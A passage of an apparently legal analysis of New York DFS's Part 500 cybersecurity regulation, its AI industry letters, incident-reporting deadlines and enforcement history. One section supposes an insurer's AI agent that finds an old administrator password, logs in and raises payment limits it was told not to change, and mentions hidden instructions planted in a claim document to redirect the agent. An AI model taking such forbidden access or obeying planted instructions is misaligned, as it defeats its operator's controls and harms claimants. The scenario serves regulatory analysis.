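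The Second Amendment added the ransomware test, the express duty to keep DFS updated and both extortion deadlines. Pillsbury's *Incident Response and Notification Checklist* also dates the duty to report incidents at affiliates and providers to the amendment, but DFS had already read part of that duty into the older text. In an answer on its website, discussed by Troutman Pepper (2022), DFS said that a firm must report an event at a provider even if the provider has already done so. The law firm pointed out that a single notice from the provider can replace hundreds about the same incident, and that the provider is the one with the facts.

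DFS replies that reports from each firm help it identify techniques and alert the industry, though one good report from the provider would often be enough for that. A stronger reason for separate reports is that DFS can learn from them which firms the attack reached and how badly it affected each one. DFS later wrote its interpretation into the regulation, and it could do the same with the interpretations in its AI letters.

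### An example: an AI-assisted attack on a vendor

A hypothetical insurer uses an outside vendor's chatbot to answer questions about claims. The vendor keeps copies of the claims files, and its contract requires it to tell the insurer about any breach within 24 hours of discovery.

| Date and time (2027) | What happens | Duty under Part 500 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2 a.m. | Attackers use an AI model to write an attack on a newly published flaw, and copy 40,000 claims files from the vendor | A cybersecurity event has occurred at a provider, but no deadline is running |
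| March 4, 9 a.m. | The vendor discovers the theft and tells the insurer at 3 p.m. | The insurer investigates |
| March 5, 10 a.m. | The insurer finds that the files contain Social Security numbers and that it must notify state authorities under the breach law. It determines that this is a cybersecurity incident | The 72 hours begin |
| March 6, noon | The insurer sends DFS a short first report | This meets the deadline of March 8, 10 a.m. |
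| March 10 | Investigators find that the attackers took 65,000 files | The insurer must update DFS; the text sets no number of days |
| March 12, 4 p.m. | The vendor pays the attackers not to publish the files | Notice of the payment is due by March 13, 4 p.m., and the written explanation by April 11 |

The last row rests on a cautious reading of Section 500.17(c), which applies to a payment "made in connection with a cybersecurity event involving the covered entity" and does not specify who pays. If a vendor's payment counts, the insurer has 24 hours to report a payment it may not know about. The insurer could require the vendor to notify it before paying.

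None of the deadlines depends on whether the attackers used AI. The insurer took 80 hours after the theft to determine that there was an incident, so it could have notified DFS as late as 152 hours after the theft and still met the 72-hour deadline. Part 500 sets no separate time limit for making that determination. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from an insurance agents' association, likewise says the clock starts when an agent's office has determined that an incident occurred. Pillsbury notes that this determination typically involves legal guidance based on forensic facts, which takes time.

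A firm that deliberately delayed deciding whether an incident had occurred would have trouble showing that it reported "as promptly as possible". For an honest firm, much of the delay comes from the vendor, so the notice clause in the vendor's contract may do more for early warning than the 72-hour rule.

### When a firm's own AI agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the insurer runs its own AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The insurer tells it to clear a backlog of claims and lets it read the files but not change payment limits. With no outsider involved, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old document, logs in with it and raises the limits.

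Part 500 has no category for this, so the answer depends on its general definition of a cybersecurity event, which covers "any act or attempt" at unauthorized access, disruption or misuse. The interpretation below is based on that text and is not an announced DFS position.

An AI agent's use of a password that nobody gave it is arguably a cybersecurity event under Part 500. It looks like unauthorized access, and the definition doesn't specify who must act or require malice. The duty to monitor authorized users also shows that the regulation isn't limited to outside attackers.

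However, words like "attempt" and "misuse" normally imply someone with a purpose. Only a person can be an authorized user under Part 500, so the agent is probably not a user. It is part of the insurer's own systems, which arguably just malfunctioned. An ordinary malfunction is not a cybersecurity event, no matter how much damage it does. American Banker makes a similar distinction about the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, which disrupted several banks but did not result from a cybersecurity incident.

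The password makes the first reading stronger here. If the agent had stayed within its permissions and wrongly closed 5,000 claims, nobody could point to unauthorized access, and the answer would depend on the open question of whether software can "misuse" a system when no human meant any harm. The case would be much easier if an outsider had hidden instructions in a claim document to make the agent close the claims, because the outsider's attempt would be an event under either reading.

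Even if the insurer decides that an event occurred, it must report the event only if one of the three tests is met. If staff reverse the new payment limits within an hour and no money has gone out, the event probably meets none of them. Sending claimants' Social Security numbers to strangers could require notice under the breach law and so meet the first test. Closing 5,000 claims by mistake could meet the second if it stopped the claims department from working normally.

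The department's reasons for wanting early notice apply only in part, because there is no attacker whose technique it could identify. But other firms may be running the same agent with similar permissions, and a warning would help them. An insurer whose agent has caused harm on the scale of the first two tests would therefore do better to report it within 72 hours than to rely on a narrow reading of "misuse".

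## The legal force of the AI letters and the limits of Part 500

DFS can fine a firm for breaching Part 500 but not for ignoring an industry letter. DFS wrote that its May 2026 general guidance "does not establish new legal requirements", as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. Cozen O'Connor's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise finds no additional requirements in the first AI letter.

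If DFS brings a case under one of the regulation's own sections, it can still cite a letter as evidence that the firm knew about a risk and as evidence of what a careful firm would have done about it. Greenberg Traurig describes "a well-established pattern" in which non-binding guidance later becomes the benchmark for examinations and enforcement.

### Rules and guidance in New York law

New York's State Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement of general applicability that implements or applies law. It excludes interpretive statements and statements of general policy that have no legal effect in themselves and are merely explanatory. Before adopting a rule, an agency must normally publish the proposal in the State Register, take public comments and publish its assessment of them. If it revises the proposal substantially, it must take comments again. An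 agency can issue guidance without these steps.

A document can legally be a rule even if the agency calls it guidance. In Roman Catholic Diocese of Albany v. New York State Department of Health (1985), New York's highest court described a rule as a fixed, general principle that an agency applies without regard to other relevant facts and circumstances. Under that test, the AI letters mostly look like guidance, because DFS lets each firm choose its measures based on its own risk assessment.

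The AI letters would be harder to defend if examiners treated their recommendations as compulsory. For example, Part 500 requires only Class A companies to have software that monitors individual computers. An examiner who faulted every mid-sized insurer for lacking it would in effect be using a letter to amend section 500.14.

DFS released an informal draft of the Second Amendment in July 2022, then took comments for 60 days on its November 2022 proposal and for 45 days on the June 2023 revision. It had to respond publicly to the comments from both rounds. But it published the AI letters in finished form, so firms had no formal chance to object to the wording first.

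### What counts as a violation

Under section 500.20, a single prohibited act or failure to meet an obligation is a violation. The section's two examples are a failure to prevent unauthorized access to nonpublic information because of noncompliance with any section of Part 500, and a material failure to comply with any section "for any 24-hour period". The second example arguably lets DFS count each day of a long failure as a separate violation.

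Part 500 sets no penalty amounts, because DFS imposes penalties under the banking, insurance and financial services laws. In setting a penalty, DFS must weigh 15 listed factors and anything else that "justice and the public interest require". The factors include the firm's good faith, whether it acted recklessly or deliberately, the harm to consumers, its finances, its past violations and how far the senior governing body took part. DFS must also consider whether the firm's policies are consistent with recognized cybersecurity frameworks, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

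None of the factors mentions industry letters. One concerns failure to follow a "disciplinary letter, letter of instructions or similar", but it also covers problems that examiners have already raised with the firm, so it probably doesn't extend to letters to the whole industry. Industry letters matter more as evidence of whether a firm acted in good faith or recklessly.

Suppose the CISO of the insurer from the earlier example, which had a 30-day patching deadline, read the May 2026 letters but changed nothing and wrote nothing down. Attackers then used a 12-day-old flaw to copy customers' Social Security numbers. DFS could charge the insurer with failing to update its risk assessment under section 500.9, or with failing to fix flaws in a "timely" way under section 500.5. It could cite the letters to show that the insurer had reason to doubt its deadline.

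If the CISO had instead recorded a good reason for keeping the deadline, such as another control that blocked attacks on those systems, DFS would have a much weaker case for recklessness. Data Protection Report advises firms to document such decisions because an undocumented refusal is "far harder to defend". Greenberg Traurig warns that merely failing to consider a voluntary measure creates risk in an examination.

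The letters have less force against small firms. Greenberg Traurig notes that DFS addresses its recommendations even to firms with the limited exemption. But the patching duty in section 500.5 doesn't apply to an exempt brokerage, so DFS would have to rely on a duty that does, such as the risk assessment.

### What executives sign each year

By April 15 each year, a firm must either certify that it materially complied with Part 500 during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify every section with which the firm did not materially comply, describe the failure, and either give a timeline for fixing it or confirm that the firm has fixed it. The highest-ranking executive must sign, along with the CISO or, if the firm has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

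A firm does not have to acknowledge merely declining a recommendation in an AI letter. But an executive who certifies compliance for 2026 also certifies that the firm updated its risk assessment if frontier AI models materially changed its risk. The certification must rest on documentation "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance, and a firm that never considered whether the models changed its risk will have no documentation on this point.

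The 2017 version required firms to certify compliance, with no allowance for minor failures. The Second Amendment requires them to certify only material compliance. Since section 500.20 does not generally limit violations to material ones, a firm can certify truthfully and still have committed a violation.

A false certification can be a violation in addition to the original security failure. According to Alston & Bird, National Securities paid $3 million in 2021 over failures in multi-factor authentication, two unreported events and a false certification for 2018. First Unum and Paul Revere, two life insurers, paid $1.8 million in another case about multi-factor authentication, which Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* treats as a warning about annual certifications. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under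 Cyber Rules* (2021) explains that DFS can also penalize firms under the Banking Law for a missing or misleading report in itself.

### Consent orders that followed earlier letters

Sidley reports that DFS has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders under Part 500, but does not name the orders. The settlements with the car insurers GEICO and Travelers are probably the best examples.

In January 2021, DFS warned several insurers, including these two, that criminals were stealing data through online tools for car insurance quotes. It directed them to review their websites immediately, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures*. On February 16, DFS issued an industry letter about the same campaign, which Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Warns of Growing Cyber Campaign to Steal NPI* (2021) describes. GEICO had reported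 a theft of driver's licence numbers through its quote tool in late January, and reported a second incident after the industry-wide warning.

In the Travelers breach that April, attackers instead used stolen credentials to enter the company's portal for agents, which had no multi-factor authentication. Travelers did not find out for more than seven months. The orders faulted both companies for doing too little "despite receiving industry alerts about ongoing cyberattacks", in the words of Autobody News' *GEICO, Travelers Fined $11.3M for Data Breaches Exposing New York Drivers’ Data*. In November 2024, GEICO agreed to pay $9.75 million and Travelers $1.55 million in settlements with DFS and the state Attorney General. The alerts made the violations harder to excuse, but the violations were still of Part 500.

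The link is weaker in the case of two Delta Dental insurers, which agreed to pay $2.25 million in April 2026. Attackers had stolen about 60,000 files from them through a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Insurance Journal's *Delta Dental Insurers to Pay New York $2.25M Over Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) mentions that DFS "alerted regulated entities of this vulnerability" in an industry letter on June 2, 2023. But the attackers took the files between May 28 and May 30, so following the letter could not have prevented the theft.

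The findings in the order rest on the regulation itself, according to WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026). The companies had no written procedure for changing how long MOVEit kept files, and their incident response plan did not adequately cover reports to regulators. They found evidence of the theft on July 6 but told DFS 162 days later, on December 15. The order also bars them from recovering the penalty through insurance or claiming a tax deduction for it.

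Other recent cases involve similarly basic failures. Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, agreed to pay $2 million in August 2025. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* lists missing multi-factor authentication and no policy for disposing of old email among the allegations. Order Express, a money services business, agreed to pay $250,000 for violations that came to light after a ransomware attack, according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*.

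| Firm | Penalty | Incident behind the case |
|---|---|---|
| GEICO | $9.75 million | Thefts of customer data, early 2021 |
| Travelers | $1.55 million | Break-in to the agents' portal, April 2021 |
| Healthplex | $2 million | Phishing attack, 2021 |
| Order Express | $250,000 | Ransomware attack, 2022 |
| Delta Dental (two companies) | $2.25 million | Theft through MOVEit, May 2023 |

No published consent order appears to rest on an AI letter. All the incidents in the table happened before DFS issued the first such letter in October 2024. Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* (2026) points out that DFS brought the Healthplex and Delta Dental cases under the regulation as it stood before November 2023. Those cases took about four and three years, respectively, to settle. At that pace, a case against a firm that ignored the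 May 2026 letters might not settle until 2029 or 2030.

DFS can also make a recommendation binding on individual firms through settlements. In October 2025, a group of car insurers agreed to penalties of $1.85 million to $3 million each, and Orrick (2025) reports that they also had to create and update an inventory of consumers' nonpublic information. DFS had recommended such inventories in its 2024 AI letter. The settlements bind these insurers to a practice that is optional for other firms, though they don't establish that the requirement came from the letter.

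### Letters or rules

The best argument for letters is speed. In May 2026 DFS warned that frontier AI models were "not yet broadly available" but might be soon. If it had proposed a rule that month and followed the timetable of the Second Amendment, it would have adopted the rule around May 2027, and the last requirements would have taken effect two years later. New York agencies can adopt emergency rules without prior comment, but these lapse after 90 days unless the agency renews them or makes them permanent, so they are poorly suited to a lasting change in the threat.

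Letters also fit the structure of Part 500. Because DFS names no products, its advice doesn't become obsolete when a new AI model replaces an old one. A firm with three employees and a bank with thousands can both use the same letter and reach different conclusions in their risk assessments. A detailed AI section would have to set one standard for both or add more exemptions.

The main drawback of issuing guidance by letter is that nobody outside DFS can correct it in advance. In 2023, comments led DFS to soften a proposed requirement that boards have cybersecurity expertise. A year later, DFS used a letter to recommend AI training for boards, and firms had no comparable opportunity to argue that this was a poor use of directors' time. Expectations can also change quickly. A firm that rebuilt its vendor program around the October 2025 letter faced a new question by September 2026, about several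 critical functions depending on one provider.

Another complaint is that DFS does not specify which of its May 2026 recommendations go beyond the minimum controls, as Greenberg Traurig observes. Each firm has to work this out for itself, and a cautious lawyer will probably advise assuming that DFS expects firms to follow most of the list. DFS could easily fix this by marking each recommendation as a restatement of Part 500 or an addition to it.

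Firms also have reason to worry that DFS will judge them in hindsight. DFS often investigates after a breach, when any patching deadline looks too long if the attackers got in before it. A consent order is a settlement, so a court doesn't normally test DFS's reading of the rule. BCLP's *NYDFS Imposes Heavy Fine and Adopts Expansive View of Multi-Factor Authentication Requirements* (2021) objected that the National Securities settlement reflected an interpretation "not evident from the plain text of the rule".

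Formal rulemaking would not fix all of this. The vague words "timely" and "material" are in Part 500 itself, which DFS adopted through formal rulemaking. If anything, a letter published before a breach reduces the problem of hindsight, because it gives firms some idea of how DFS will read those words. BCLP objected to an interpretation that first became public in an enforcement action, which is worse for firms than learning it from a letter.

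The lack of public comment is therefore the more serious objection, but DFS could address much of it and still use letters. It could publish a draft letter, take comments for a few weeks and then issue the final version, as it has already done for AI in insurance. Emergency alerts could stay as they are.

### What Part 500 does not reach

Part 500 protects systems and data, but an insurer's pricing model can be secure and still produce unfair prices for some groups. DFS addressed this problem in a separate circular letter on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, issued in July 2024 after it invited comments on a draft that January. McDermott Will & Emery mentions this letter as a forerunner of the cybersecurity letter. The circular letter is based on insurance and anti-discrimination law. In it, DFS tells insurers to test whether their models and outside consumer data have unlawful discriminatory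 effects, and to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Part 500 still applies to the security of the customer data used in these models.

Consumer-facing AI agents raise a similar problem. If a bank's agent steers customers toward a credit card because the card's issuer pays for the recommendation, the customers may lose money even though no one has gained unauthorized access to a system. *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators want to know who pays for these recommendations. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) had already reported in June that Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow was interested in maintaining long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows.

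The department's request for information, reported in December 2026, goes well beyond cybersecurity. According to Insurance Journal, it also covers the uses, benefits and risks of AI agents, how firms use and train on data, and what controls they place on an agent's actions. The uses DFS has identified range from comparing prices and cancelling subscriptions to personalized financial advice. Asrow described the exercise as essential to "developing clear expectations". In this case, DFS is seeking information before it states its expectations, though it has not yet announced what form they will take.

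Part 500 also does not bind AI developers without a DFS licence, except through any contract terms that licensed firms can get them to accept. DFS has separate powers over some of these developers under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). According to Davis Wright Tremaine, amendments to the Act let DFS make rules for large frontier AI developers' risk governance, oversee it and enforce the requirements. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so these duties did not yet bind developers in early December 2026. DFS will share enforcement with the Attorney General, Letitia James, who in November created a unit that will lead it, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026).

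These powers could address risks much earlier than Part 500 does. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Under Part 500, DFS can require a bank to prepare for an attack by such a model, but it can't require an unlicensed developer to keep the model under control.
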